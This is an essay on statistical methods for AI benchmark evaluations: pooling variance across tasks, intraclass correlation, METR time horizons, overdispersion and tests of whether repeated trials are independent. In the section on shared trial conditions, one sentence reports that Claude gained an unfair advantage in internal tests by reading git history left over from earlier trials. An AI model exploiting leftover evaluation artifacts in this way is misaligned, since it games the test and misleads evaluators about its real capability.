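Ignatiadis and Roquain (2026), in *Empirical Bayes prepivoting under group invariance*, present a test for differences that requires errors to be symmetric around zero but does not assume normality or limma's distribution of variances. This could suit comparisons between two AI systems, because if both have the same distribution of scores on a task, the difference between a trial of one and a trial of the other is symmetric, however skewed the scores are.

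The method flips the signs of these differences to see what chance could produce. Three pairs of trials have only eight sign patterns, so a separate test of one task could never give a two-sided p-value below 0.25. Ignatiadis and Roquain therefore combine the sign-flipped results from all tasks into one reference distribution, while using moderated variances to rank the tasks. The standard procedure keeps the false discovery rate below 1.93 times the chosen level, and a modified one keeps it below the chosen level. Both guarantees require the tasks to be independent. They apply only to the comparison between systems, and the method doesn't make any task's variance estimate more accurate.

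limma also assumes that a gene has the same variance in both groups. Two AI systems can easily break this assumption, because one may be reliable on a task where the other is erratic. Ling and colleagues simulated 5,000 comparisons with three measurements in one group and three to nine in the other, and with different variances in the two groups. An ordinary t-test that assumed equal variances exceeded its intended false discovery rate as soon as the second group had one extra measurement. Their remedy is to estimate how the two variances are distributed across genes, either jointly or through their ratio. Running both systems the same number of times on each task is a simpler precaution, though it doesn't correct the variance estimates.

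### A hundred tasks instead of ten thousand genes

A benchmark has far fewer tasks than a cell has genes, which makes the prior weight hard to estimate. If the true weight is 4 and there are 2 degrees of freedom per unit, the excess variance of the log variances is 0.65. With 10,000 genes, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.04, and one standard error either way gives a weight between 3.8 and 4.2. With 100 tasks, the standard error is about 0.42, and the same range runs from 2.7 to 10.

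For a task with a sample variance of 0.04 and a trend value of 0.10, the weight hardly matters, since the moderated variance is 0.07 at the lower weight and 0.09 at the higher. For a task with a sample variance of 0.40, the moderated variance falls from 0.23 at the lower weight to 0.15 at the higher. The uncertainty is therefore greatest for the tasks that look most erratic. These figures also assume that the trend curve is known, but limma's standard curve has up to four adjustable parameters, which the evaluator would have to estimate from the same 100 noisy variances.

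## Do tasks of different difficulty invalidate pooling?

An evaluator can pool tasks by assuming they all have the same variance, by assuming one prior distribution for their success probabilities, or by fitting one trend across them. Differences in difficulty do not invalidate an average of per-task variances, and an error bar on a benchmark score requires only that average. They become a problem when an evaluator applies a number estimated from many tasks to one of them.

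### One variance for every task

Suppose a system attempts three tasks five times each, with success probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. The within-task variances are 0.0475, 0.25 and 0.0475, which average 0.115. The table shows the effect of using that average for every task.

| Success probability | True standard error of the pass rate | Standard error from the shared variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
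| 0.05 | 9.7 points | 15.2 points | 56% too wide |
| 0.5 | 22.4 points | 15.2 points | 32% too narrow |
| 0.95 | 9.7 points | 15.2 points | 56% too wide |

The shared value still gives the correct standard error for the average score on the three tasks, 8.8 points. It gives the wrong standard error for each individual task, and more trials don't fix this because the true and assumed standard errors shrink at the same rate. With enough trials for the bell curve to apply, a 95% interval based on the shared value would contain the true success probability 82% of the time for the middle task and 99.8% of the time for each of the other two. These rates average 94%, so an evaluator who checked only the average would barely notice the error.

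A shared variance can still be the better choice when trials are very few. In the example of 160 tasks with three trials each, it had a smaller typical error than separate estimates for each task. But it can't show which tasks are erratic, and it understates the noise on those tasks.

Statisticians have an old trick for making one variance fit every success probability, which is to change the scale. Brown (2008), in *In-season prediction of batting averages*, applied it to baseball players, whose attempts to hit the ball are also passes and failures. For c successes in m trials, the transformed score is

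X = arcsin √((c + 1/4) / (m + 1/2))

The variance of X is about 1/(4m), whatever the success probability. Brown found that this approximation works reasonably well with at least 12 trials and a success probability above about 0.15. With five trials, the approximation gives a variance of 0.05. The actual variance is 0.052 for a task with a success probability of 0.5, but only 0.017 for a task with a success probability of 0.05. The transformation therefore reduces the difference in variance between easy and middling tasks but doesn't eliminate it, and evaluators with three or five trials can't rely on it.

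### What the intraclass correlation measures

Mustahsan and colleagues propose that evaluators report the intraclass correlation, or ICC, next to accuracy. It is the between-task share of the total variance:

ICC = τ² / (τ² + average within-task variance)

Their statistical model adds a task effect and a random error to an overall mean, and it assumes the errors have the same variance on every task. Pass/fail tasks of different difficulty violate that assumption, but the ICC is still valid because the shared variance is estimated by averaging the variances of the separate tasks. For the three tasks above, τ² is 0.135 and the ICC is 0.135/0.25, or 0.54, which is correct for the set as a whole.

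The ICC is harder to interpret than to estimate because it rises both when an agent is more consistent on each task and when tasks differ more from one another. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two models with web search 64 times on each GAIA question. On the hardest level, the ICC was 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5, which they describe as a dramatic improvement in consistency. The last column of the table is calculated from their published ICCs and between-task variances.

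| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Average within-task variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.043 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 |

On Level 3, GPT-5's results varied more than twice as much from trial to trial as GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o failed almost every attempt and so had little room to vary. GPT-5 still had the higher ICC, because its between-task variance was about eight times as large. GPT-5 was clearly steadier on the average question only on Level 1.

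Mustahsan and colleagues also suggest the ICC as a tiebreaker between agents with similar accuracy, which is sound. Two agents with the same accuracy on the same tasks have the same total variance, so the one with the higher ICC has the lower within-task variance. In their example of two agents at 73% accuracy, ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30 correspond to average within-task variances of about 0.07 and 0.14.

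Few trials make the ICC too high. For GPT-4o on Level 3, it fell from 0.428 with two trials per question to 0.304 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues explain that small samples overstate the differences between questions, and recommend 8 to 32 trials or more, depending on the tasks. Much of this bias comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the question averages as the between-question variance, τ², without subtracting the trial noise in those averages. For GPT-5 on Level 2, this noise should raise the ICC from 0.745 to about 0.77 with two trials, and the observed value was 0.774. Subtracting the average within-question variance divided by the number of trials per question would remove most of the bias without more trials.

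### Transferring noise from one experiment to another

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a different equal-variance assumption, that a modified agent's overall score and cost vary from run to run as much as its unmodified baseline's do. They tested a code-search tool and two sets of written instructions as ways to make coding agents cheaper. With four agent configurations and two benchmarks, they had 24 modified versions and eight baselines. Running all of them three times would have cost about $7,500, so they ran the baselines three times and 15 of the modified versions only once.

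If s is the standard deviation of the three baseline runs, the difference between one new run and the baseline average has a standard error of s × √(1 + 1/3). Hu and colleagues counted a difference as robust if it was at least 1.645 times this standard error, or about 1.90 × s.

Differences in difficulty matter less here because the modified agent and its baseline attempt the same tasks. The noise in the overall pass rate depends on the average of p_i(1 − p_i), where p_i is the probability of success on task i. That average changes little unless the modification moves p_i toward or away from 0.5 on many tasks.

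Hu and colleagues checked the assumption by running the other nine modified versions three times each. The standard deviation of the pass rate was between 0.17 and 1.33 times the baseline's. For cost, the ratio was between 0.28 and 1.38 in eight versions and 2.39 in the ninth, for which they used the larger observed noise instead of the baseline's.

Three runs are a weak check on any single version. If a modification doubled the standard deviation, the observed ratio would still be 1.38 or lower about a third of the time. The nine checks together make a general doubling unlikely, although several share a baseline and so aren't independent. Hu and colleagues add that all the single-run differences they called robust would remain so if the noise were 1.5 times as large as assumed.

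They could have checked the pass rates more precisely without more runs. Each run covered between 87 and 200 tasks, and Wang's simulations showed that averaging the per-task variances gives a far steadier estimate than the spread of a few overall scores. Their check supports using a noise estimate from one version of an agent for another version on the same benchmark, but not using one from an easy task for a hard task.

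### One prior for tasks of different difficulty

Tasks of different difficulty can share a prior, because the prior describes how their success probabilities differ. The tasks do need to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their names before the first trial wouldn't change the probability the evaluator assigns to any set of results.

Exchangeable tasks can turn out to be very different. They stop being exchangeable when the evaluator knows something relevant to their difficulty and leaves it out of the model. For example, the company that wants to automate refunds knows which task is the refund task, but this breaks exchangeability only if the company also has reason to think that refunds are harder or easier than the other tasks.

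Suppose a benchmark has 100 short tasks, each with a success probability of 0.9, and 100 long tasks, each with a success probability of 0.5. The within-task variance is 0.09 for the short tasks and 0.25 for the long ones. An evaluator who ignores length could use a beta prior with the right mean (0.7) and between-task variance (0.04), roughly Beta(3, 1.3). The table compares the variance estimates from this prior, from a prior that allows for two groups but doesn't use task length, and from an evaluator who does use it.

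| Passes in 3 trials | One beta prior | Two-group prior, length ignored | Short task, length used | Long task, length used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Under the beta prior, the estimates average 0.145 for the short tasks, which is 61% too high, and 0.195 for the long ones, which is 22% too low. The average over all 200 tasks is correct, so these errors would not show up in the error bar on the benchmark score. If the system happens to pass a long task three times, the estimate for that task is 0.13, about half the true value.

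Allowing for two groups helps little, because three trials are rarely enough to tell which group a task belongs to. The averages become 0.135 and 0.205. Using the length removes the error. In a real benchmark, tasks within each group would also differ, so the groups would need separate priors or a shared regression with length as a predictor.

### Baseball players and brain scans

Brown's baseball data are a real case of a population with two peaks. Pitchers are not chosen for their hitting, and in the first half of the 2005 season their success rate averaged 0.153, compared with 0.255 for everyone else. Brown used the first-half results of 567 players to predict their second half. The table gives each method's estimated squared error as a fraction of the error from using the player's own average. Each column has its own baseline, so errors are comparable only within a column.

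| Prediction | All players together | Non-pitchers only | Pitchers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's own average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the whole group | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Bell-shaped prior | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Prior with a free shape | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

Predicting the overall average for every player worked better than using each player's own record, even with pitchers and non-pitchers mixed together. So pooling very different players helped, though the best prior was one that could take a two-peaked shape. Once Brown separated the groups, the group average did about as well as any other method. When he used only the first month's results, it was the best predictor. Evaluators with a handful of trials per task have similarly little data.

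The free-shape prior did relatively badly for the 81 pitchers, probably because estimating its shape requires data on more players. Many benchmarks have no more than 81 tasks.

Brown also tried a second way of fitting the bell-shaped prior. Its error on all players together was 0.90, worse than predicting the overall average for every player. He attributes this mainly to better hitters getting more attempts. The method gives the most weight to players with many attempts, whose abilities are more alike, so it underestimates how much players differ in general. Evaluators can avoid this problem by giving every task the same number of trials.

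These results are about success rates, and the percentages are not estimates for AI tasks. But for pass/fail tasks the variance follows from the success probability, so a prior that gets the success probability wrong will also get the variance wrong.

The statistician Bradley Efron has studied which problems belong in one analysis. In *Rejoinder*, Efron (2008) warned that the answer isn't always "All the ones the investigator put on my desk." His main example, from *Simultaneous inference* (Efron, 2008), uses brain scans of six dyslexic children and six others, compared at 15,443 locations. An analysis of the whole brain, set to keep the expected share of false findings at 10%, found 198 locations where the groups differed, nine of them in the back half. When Efron analyzed the halves separately with the same method, he found none in the back and 281 in the front, about 90 more than the combined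 analysis had found there.

Dividing the data further changed the answer again. In the band around most of the 198 locations, all scores were shifted upward, either because of the scanner or because of a real difference. A separate analysis of 1,956 locations in that band compared each with its neighbors and found nothing significant. So smaller groups don't automatically give truer results, because the evaluator has to decide what each unit should be compared with.

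Small groups also hold too little data. Efron considers a fully separate analysis too much to ask of fewer than a few hundred cases, and instead corrects the combined result:

chance of a false finding in the group = chance in the combined analysis × R

At a given score, R is the group's share of the cases with no real difference divided by its share of all cases. If, at that score, the group contributes 1% of the cases with no real difference and 2% of all cases, R is one half, and a finding in the group is half as likely to be false as the combined analysis suggests.

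Efron was testing for differences, not estimating variances, so his formula doesn't carry over to repeated trials, but the idea behind it does. A benchmark with ten categories of ten tasks can't support a separate prior for each category, but the evaluator can use partial pooling, as HiBayES does. Efron wrote that his work attacks the problem "without conquering it", and *On The Problem of Relevance in Statistical Inference* (2020) still describes the problem as long neglected.

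### Tasks that don't belong

A shared prior distorts the estimate for a single odd task more than the estimates for a large group of odd tasks, because one task barely affects the prior's shape. How to handle an odd task depends on when the evaluator learns that it is odd. If the evaluator knows beforehand that a task requires a website the agent has no permission to open, the task isn't exchangeable with the others and should stay out of the pool.

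Removing a task only because its results look odd is risky. Among hundreds of tasks with three trials each, the system will fail a few every time by bad luck. Taking these out of the pool and judging them by their own trials brings back the exaggeration that pooling was meant to correct. It is better to decide in advance on a prior with a separate group for tasks the system can't do. The estimate for a task that failed three times then depends on how common such tasks are compared with how often the system would fail an ordinary task three times. With so few trials, it will often remain uncertain which group a task belongs to, and the estimated variance should reflect that.

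### A trend in difficulty

METR's model of success against task length is the best-known example of a trend fitted across AI tasks. It uses about 230 tasks from some 80 families of similar tasks. Each AI model usually attempts a task eight times, for a pass or a fail. If t is the time that a person needs, the predicted success probability is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the AI model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, and β sets how steeply the predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β to the results, weighting each task in a family of n tasks by 1/√n so that large families don't dominate. The 80% time horizon, where the predicted chance of success is 0.8, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

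Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon of any model in March 2026. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours and its 80% horizon about 70 minutes, so β was about 0.6. METR doesn't use the curve to estimate variances. An evaluator who did would get 0.25 for a 12-hour task and 0.16 for a 70-minute task, which would be right only if all tasks of the same length had the same success probability.

In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR described how much the horizons depend on the choice of curve. Until that month, its software included a penalty that shrank β toward zero. Zero was a poor target because it would mean that task length makes no difference to success. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

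METR also tried a better target, pulling each model's β toward the average over all models. Predictions for new tasks kept improving as the pull grew stronger, so the final version used one β for all models. METR tested it by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family from the rest. The single β had the lowest error of all the curves tried. Pooling clearly helped here, although METR pooled across AI models and tested predictions of success rates, not variances.

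A few unexpected results can change the whole fitted curve. METR's formula predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them, and those failures flatten the curve. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

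Tasks of the same length can also differ in kind, which a curve based on length alone can't represent. Excluding METR's public tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to just over seven hours. METR traced the drop mostly to a handful of research tasks that involve optimizing code or models, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at.

One of the alternative curves in the note allows for such differences. It draws each task's success probability from a beta distribution centered on the predicted value, p, with a variance of 0.1 × p(1 − p). This gives the prediction the weight of nine trials, by the formulas for the beta distribution, and makes the average within-task variance 10% smaller than the curve alone would suggest. But the 0.1 is an assumption, not an estimate from the results.

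### A typical task and a random task

Moss's informal online analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. It used a model from educational testing, in which each student has an ability and each exam question has a difficulty. In Moss's version, an AI task's difficulty is a linear function of the logarithm of its length, plus a random amount specific to that task. Moss found that the random amount was large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

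With so much spread, "the success probability for a one-hour task" could mean the probability on a one-hour task of average difficulty or the average probability over all one-hour tasks. Suppose the first is 0.8 and the odds of success are inversely proportional to task length. A task 4.7 times as hard then has a success probability of 0.46, and one 4.7 times as easy has 0.95. The average of those two is about 0.70, because the probability can fall further from 0.8 than it can rise. For the average over all tasks to reach 0.8, the evaluator has to choose a shorter length. At 0.5, the probability can fall as far as it can rise, so the two definitions agree.

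Moss found that the 80% horizon for a typical task was about ten times the horizon for a random one, and sometimes more. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 21 minutes and 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons described typical tasks and overstated what a model could do on a random one.

One of the people behind METR's model replied that its curve is closer to the second definition. METR fits it to the results of all tasks, including those unusually hard or easy for their length, which already flattens the curve. Moss accepted that calling METR's figures "typical" had been wrong, but doubted that a simple curve could capture the average over random tasks without modelling the spread.

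The size of the gap remains in dispute. Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, agreed that the random task is the right one to consider. But his Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were many times shorter. Barry suspects the difference comes from tasks whose length was estimated without timing a person. By his count, people have completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks under timed conditions. Moss's model treats all recorded lengths as exact, so any mistake in them looks like a real difference in difficulty. Barry defined the horizon only for tasks that people had completed.

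METR's March note puts 80% of estimated task lengths within a factor of four of the true value, and 80% of single timed attempts within a factor of about three. Moss also expects the gap to shrink once a model accounts for errors in task length, and thinks 80% horizons currently depend heavily on prior assumptions.

The disagreement matters less for estimating variance than for estimating time horizons. A variance predicted from a task's recorded length will be wrong whether the task is unusually hard or somebody recorded the wrong length, so both belong in the residual spread. With Moss's spread and the same assumption about odds as before, tasks at the 50% horizon would have an average within-task variance of about 0.18. The curve alone gives 0.25, which is roughly 40% too high. METR's alternative curve, with its assumed 0.1, would give 0.225. Evaluators can therefore reasonably base pooling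 on a trend in difficulty only if they also estimate how far tasks depart from it.

### A test with hidden trials

Evaluators could settle much of this with data from tasks that someone has already run many times. They would hide most of the trials, estimate each task's variance from three to five of them, and see how large the errors are on easy, middling and hard tasks. The runs by Mustahsan and colleagues, with 64 trials on each of 165 GAIA questions, would be suitable. The test could work as follows:

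1. Draw four trials of each task at random. Estimate every task's variance from these by each method: one shared variance, the task's own trials, one prior for all tasks, a prior for each GAIA level, and a trend.
2. Use 30 of the remaining trials to sort the tasks into bands by pass rate.
3. Use the last 30 to calculate an unbiased variance for each task, as the reference.
4. Compare the estimates with the reference within each band, and repeat with new random draws.

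Sorting tasks by difficulty and scoring the variance estimates require separate trials. A task with a success probability of 0.05 will fail all 30 of 30 trials about 21% of the time. If the same trials were used for both purposes, those failures would classify the task as impossible and set its reference variance to zero, so a method that correctly estimated the variance as 0.0475 would look wrong.

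Even thirty trials give only a rough reference estimate of a single task's variance. At a success probability of 0.05, the estimate's standard error is about 0.036, nearly as large as the variance. But this noise adds the same amount, on average, to every method's squared error, so it doesn't favor any of them. Brown dealt with the same problem by subtracting the expected noise in the second-half results from his prediction errors.

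The evaluator should look at squared errors within each band, since pooling methods will always be somewhat biased there. Even a correct prior pulls middling tasks toward the rest and makes their variances too low. The average error within groups known in advance, such as the GAIA levels, is a better check on exchangeability. If one prior for all tasks gives variances that are consistently too high on one level and too low on another, the levels contain information the prior should have used. With only 26 questions on Level 3, that comparison would be imprecise, and the evaluator would want to repeat it on other benchmarks.

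Drawing trials at random would hide any change in the agent's success probability over time, because both the estimate and the reference would mix early and late trials. An evaluator who suspects such a change should estimate from the earliest trials and score the estimate against the later ones, as Brown did with the two halves of the season.

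## Are repeated trials independent?

The formula p_i(1 − p_i)/m gives the variance of a task's pass rate only if the trials are independent and the success probability stays at p_i throughout. Independence means that, once p_i is known, the results of the other trials don't help predict a trial's result. If trials tend to succeed or fail together, ten of them provide less information than ten independent trials would.

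Let ρ be the correlation between two trials of the same task. The variance of the sum of m scores includes m variances of p_i(1 − p_i) and m(m − 1) covariances of ρ × p_i(1 − p_i). Dividing by m² gives

variance of the pass rate = p_i(1 − p_i)/m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians call the last factor the design effect. With ten trials and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1.9, so the ten trials give as much information as about 5.3 independent ones. At a success probability of 0.5, the standard error rises from 15.8 to 21.8 percentage points. Adding trials to the same batch helps less and less, because the batch can never give more information than 1/ρ independent trials, which is ten here.

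The evaluator will also underestimate the variance, because a condition that affects every trial in a batch doesn't make their results differ from one another. On average, the usual estimate from a task's own trials is (1 − ρ) times the true variance. In the example, that is 0.225 instead of 0.25, so the evaluator would report a standard error of about 15 points when the real one is 21.8. Averaging across tasks, borrowing from other tasks and fitting a trend don't correct this, because they all use the same batch of results.

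### What trials can share

Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations recommends starting every trial from a clean environment, because leftover files, cached data or exhausted resources can make several trials fail together. Leftover files can also help the agent. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the record of code changes) from previous trials.

If the developer updates the model halfway through an evaluation, the earlier trials share one success probability and the later ones another. A server fault that lasts an hour affects every trial in that hour.

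A grading error can also affect every trial. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. The faults in the benchmark included a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the errors and used a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. Trials are dependent when they share conditions that last for one batch and may change in the next. An error like this lowers p_i in every batch, so the trials can still be independent, but they underestimate how often the system solves the task, and running more of them on another day wouldn't reveal the error.

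### Counts that spread too widely

Researchers usually check for dependence by looking for overdispersion, which means that success counts vary more than they would if the trials were independent and had the modelled success probability. The result therefore depends on how accurate the modelled probability is.

*Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, 2026) uses a Rasch model from educational testing, in which the log-odds of success equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. The paper compares a binomial version, which treats trials as independent at that probability, with a beta-binomial version. The beta-binomial version adds one parameter, the concentration κ, which plays the same role as a + b in a beta prior. In this version, two trials of the same agent on the same task have a correlation of 1/(κ + 1), so a very large κ makes it nearly identical to the binomial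 version.

The beta-binomial version fitted much better on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. The agents' ranking hardly changed, but Buran and Čadek conclude that standard methods substantially underestimate uncertainty.

Two related studies tested whether language models could find known security flaws in software. In *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, Simecek, Čadek and Buran (2026) ran 50 models ten times each on 50 flaws they had chosen because detection varied from run to run. They estimated κ at about 6.8, which implies a correlation of about 0.13.

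In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 95 flaws. Each model made four passes over the flaws with a generated briefing about the code and four without, for 7,600 results. The researchers compared statistical models by ELPD, which measures how well a model predicts results left out of the fit. The binomial Rasch model scored 155 points worse than the beta-binomial one, with a standard error of 21.

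All three studies come from AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding security flaws, and they share authors and methods. But a gap of seven standard errors is far too large to be chance, so the results don't fit independent trials with the success probabilities given by the Rasch model.

### Two explanations for the same counts

The trials could be dependent, or the Rasch model's success probabilities could be wrong. Counts from one batch can't distinguish these explanations, because both can produce exactly the same distribution of counts.

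Statisticians have known about this problem for a century. Coly, Yao and colleagues trace it to early work on disease and accidents in *Distributions to model overdispersed count data* (2016). Greenwood and Yule explained clusters of cases in 1920 by differences in risk between people, while Eggenberger and Pólya explained them in 1923 by contagion, where one case makes others more likely. Feller pointed out in 1943 that the two explanations produced the same distribution.

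The same is true of passes and failures. In the earlier example of 160 tasks with three trials each, the fitted prior gave a 31.25% chance of three passes. That calculation assumed that tasks differ and trials are independent. But suppose instead that all 160 tasks are identical and that the chance of passing the next trial is

(0.5 + passes so far) / (1 + trials so far)

An agent might behave roughly like this if successful trials left useful code behind and failed ones left broken files. Its chance of passing is 0.5 on the first trial, 0.75 after one pass and 0.833 after two. The chance of three passes is again 31.25%, and the other pass counts also have the same probabilities as before. The average within-task variance is 0.125 if the tasks differ and the trials are independent, but every trial in a clean environment has a variance of 0.25 if the tasks are identical and earlier results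 affect later ones.

The two explanations also give very different error bars. The table uses κ = 6.8 and a modelled success probability of 0.5. In the dependent case, all trials of a task belong to one batch.

| | True success probabilities differ, trials independent | True success probability always 0.5, trials dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance of one trial | 0.218 | 0.25 |
| Standard error of a task's pass rate, 10 trials | 14.8 points | 23.2 points |
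| Standard error of a task's pass rate, 100 trials | 4.7 points | 18.5 points |

A binomial model with a success probability of 0.5 would give a standard deviation of 15.8 percentage points for ten trials. This is slightly too high if the true success probabilities differ, and much too low if the trials are dependent. Buran and Čadek's warning about uncertainty applies to estimates of an agent's general ability in either case, because unexplained differences between tasks also make ability harder to estimate. It applies to the score on a fixed set of tasks only if the trials are dependent.

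### What the HoF-Bench comparison supports

Some of HoF-Bench's overdispersion does come from wrong success probabilities. The Rasch model assumes that a stronger scanner (the AI model plus its software) raises the log-odds of finding every flaw by the same amount. Simecek and colleagues also tried a version in which the increase can differ between flaws. This reduced the binomial model's deficit from 155 points to 110, with the trials still treated as independent. The same change didn't improve the beta-binomial model, probably because its extra parameter had already accounted for the misfit.

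Even the more flexible version ranks the flaws' difficulty too rigidly if different models are good at finding different flaws, as Simecek and colleagues report. One pass from each of the four leading models found 68 flaws on average, while four passes of the strongest model found 65. Under the Rasch model, the strongest scanner has the best chance on every flaw, so four independent passes of it should find at least as many as a mixed group. The difference is small and could also arise if repeated passes were dependent. But Simecek and colleagues attribute it to blind spots that only partly overlap, and the Rasch model can't represent success probabilities that differ in this way.

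They also describe κ in two opposite ways. They first write that a smaller κ means passes on the same flaw "agree less than independent coin flips would predict", but a few lines later they take the better fit as confirming that passes are "more correlated than binomial sampling allows". Only the second description matches the formula. If the modelled success probability is 0.5, four independent passes have a 12.5% chance of all giving the same result. Under the beta-binomial model, that chance is 23% when κ is 6.8 and 55% when κ is 1.

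The confusion may come from the word "overdispersion". Success counts vary more from one flaw to another than the binomial model predicts, because the passes on each flaw agree more often. *Silent Failures* has a similar problem in its abstract, where it takes overdispersion to mean that "repeated trials vary more than a binomial model predicts". Trials by the same model on the same flaw in fact vary less among themselves than the binomial model predicts. The abstract also describes the ten runs as independent, which is consistent with the results only if the success probabilities differ by more than the paper's model allows. Buran and Čadek more carefully describe the improved fit only as "consistent with high overdispersion".

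The better fit shows that success probabilities calculated only from an agent's ability and a task's difficulty can badly misstate how much the agent's results vary on that task, but it doesn't show that the trials are dependent.

### Ten ratings worth one or two

Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven language models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model rated 250 items ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 ratings. On the subset with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the correlation between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten ratings therefore gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, according to the design-effect formula.

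Zhang and Martinez conclude that repeated ratings are not independent draws around a stable probability for each item. But they measured the correlation across all items with the same correct verdict, so it includes differences in difficulty between items. For example, suppose a judge accepts half of the correct answers with probability 0.05 and the other half with probability 0.95, and every rating is an independent draw. The variance of the success probabilities is then 0.2025 and the total variance is 0.25, so the measured correlation is 0.81. With that correlation, ten ratings of an item appear to be worth only 1.2 independent ratings, when in fact all ten are independent.

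Their description of the beta-binomial model allows for this. They write that the model is equivalent to giving each item its own probability of acceptance and treating the ratings as independent given that probability. They also say that the measured correlation reflects differences in error rate between items. They tried to account for those differences using the models' own difficulty ratings, but these removed at most 35% of the excess variation, and less than 15% for four of the six models with usable data. Much of the rest could still come from difficulty that the models failed to report.

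The figure of one to two is correct for estimating a judge's average error rate, which is Zhang and Martinez's purpose. Ten ratings of one item give little information about how the judge does on other items, just as extra trials on one task give little information about the population of tasks. Zhang and Martinez's binomial model didn't account for this, and its 95% intervals for how often a judge accepts wrong answers missed the true value in all 42 settings. But the figure doesn't apply to the variance on a single item. In the example, ten ratings estimate the judge's acceptance rate on one item with a standard error of 6.9 points, exactly what the formula for independent trials gives.

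### One task, every three hours

Evidence of real dependence has to come from trials run at different times. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance and Its Implications*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They scored the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The average score didn't drift over the three months, but they found six significant cycles, lasting from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days, to which they attributed 20.3% of the variance. They suggest that providers may use cheaper processing when demand is high, though they couldn't observe this directly.

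The 20.3% is a share of the variance of ten-answer averages, in which most of the ordinary noise has cancelled out. For single answers, cycles of that size would mean a correlation of only about 0.025. Collecting ten answers at one time would then give a design effect of 1.22 and a standard error about 11% larger. Collecting 100 would give a design effect of about 3.5 and nearly double the standard error.

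Even this small dependence is uncertain. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so an average of ten independent answers should have a variance of 0.0068. Cycles as large as those reported should raise it to about 0.0083. The reported strengths of the six cycles add up to 0.0014. If the 20.3% is that sum divided by the variance of the averages, the variance was about 0.0069, almost exactly what independent answers would give. The cycles did exceed a threshold based on shuffled data, but a search over many cycle lengths will attribute some pure noise to cycles. The study also covers only one model and one problem, and it does not cover agents, which have more ways to affect one another's environment.

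### Separating the two explanations

Giving every combination of task and system its own success probability avoids relying on a model of difficulty. But with a single batch of trials, independence can't be tested this way, because a success probability of 0.8 fits eight passes out of ten perfectly whether or not the trials were independent.

An evaluator can check for independence by running a second batch of trials at another time. Suppose they run each task m times today and m times next week, and get pass rates r₁ and r₂. If the trials are independent and task i's success probability p_i hasn't changed, (r₁ − r₂)²/2 is on average p_i(1 − p_i)/m. The usual unbiased variance within each batch, divided by m, estimates the same quantity. The evaluator can average both estimates over all tasks and divide the between-batch average by the within-batch average, which should give a ratio close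 to 1. Differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect the comparison, because each task is compared only with itself.

If trials within a batch have correlation ρ and the batches are independent of each other, the expected ratio is approximately

(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (1 − ρ)

With five trials per batch and a correlation of 0.13, the ratio is about 1.7. If trials were independent, the ratio for 100 tasks with success probabilities near 0.5 would usually fall between 0.7 and 1.3, so 1,000 trials would be enough to detect a correlation of that size. The test would be weaker if results varied on only a few tasks. It also can't detect the effect of conditions that last through both batches, so running both on the same afternoon would not reveal a weekly cycle.

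Zhang and Martinez suggest testing their model by collecting different numbers of ratings per item. This would check whether one correlation fits batches of every size, but it might not distinguish the effects of lasting differences between items from those of conditions shared within a batch.

HoF-Bench contains something close to a second batch, because every model attempted every flaw both with and without the briefing. The briefing made little difference overall, adding 21 detections among 950 combinations of model and flaw. If a model finds a flaw more often than the Rasch model predicts in both conditions, the likely explanation is a lasting difference in success probability. If the excess appears only without the briefing, the result is harder to interpret, because the briefing may have changed the chances of finding particular flaws.

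Evaluators who recorded the order of their trials can use a simpler check, which compares pass rates between the early and late halves of each task's trials, and then between the odd-numbered and even-numbered trials. If the early and late rates differ more than the odd and even rates, the success probability probably changed during the evaluation.

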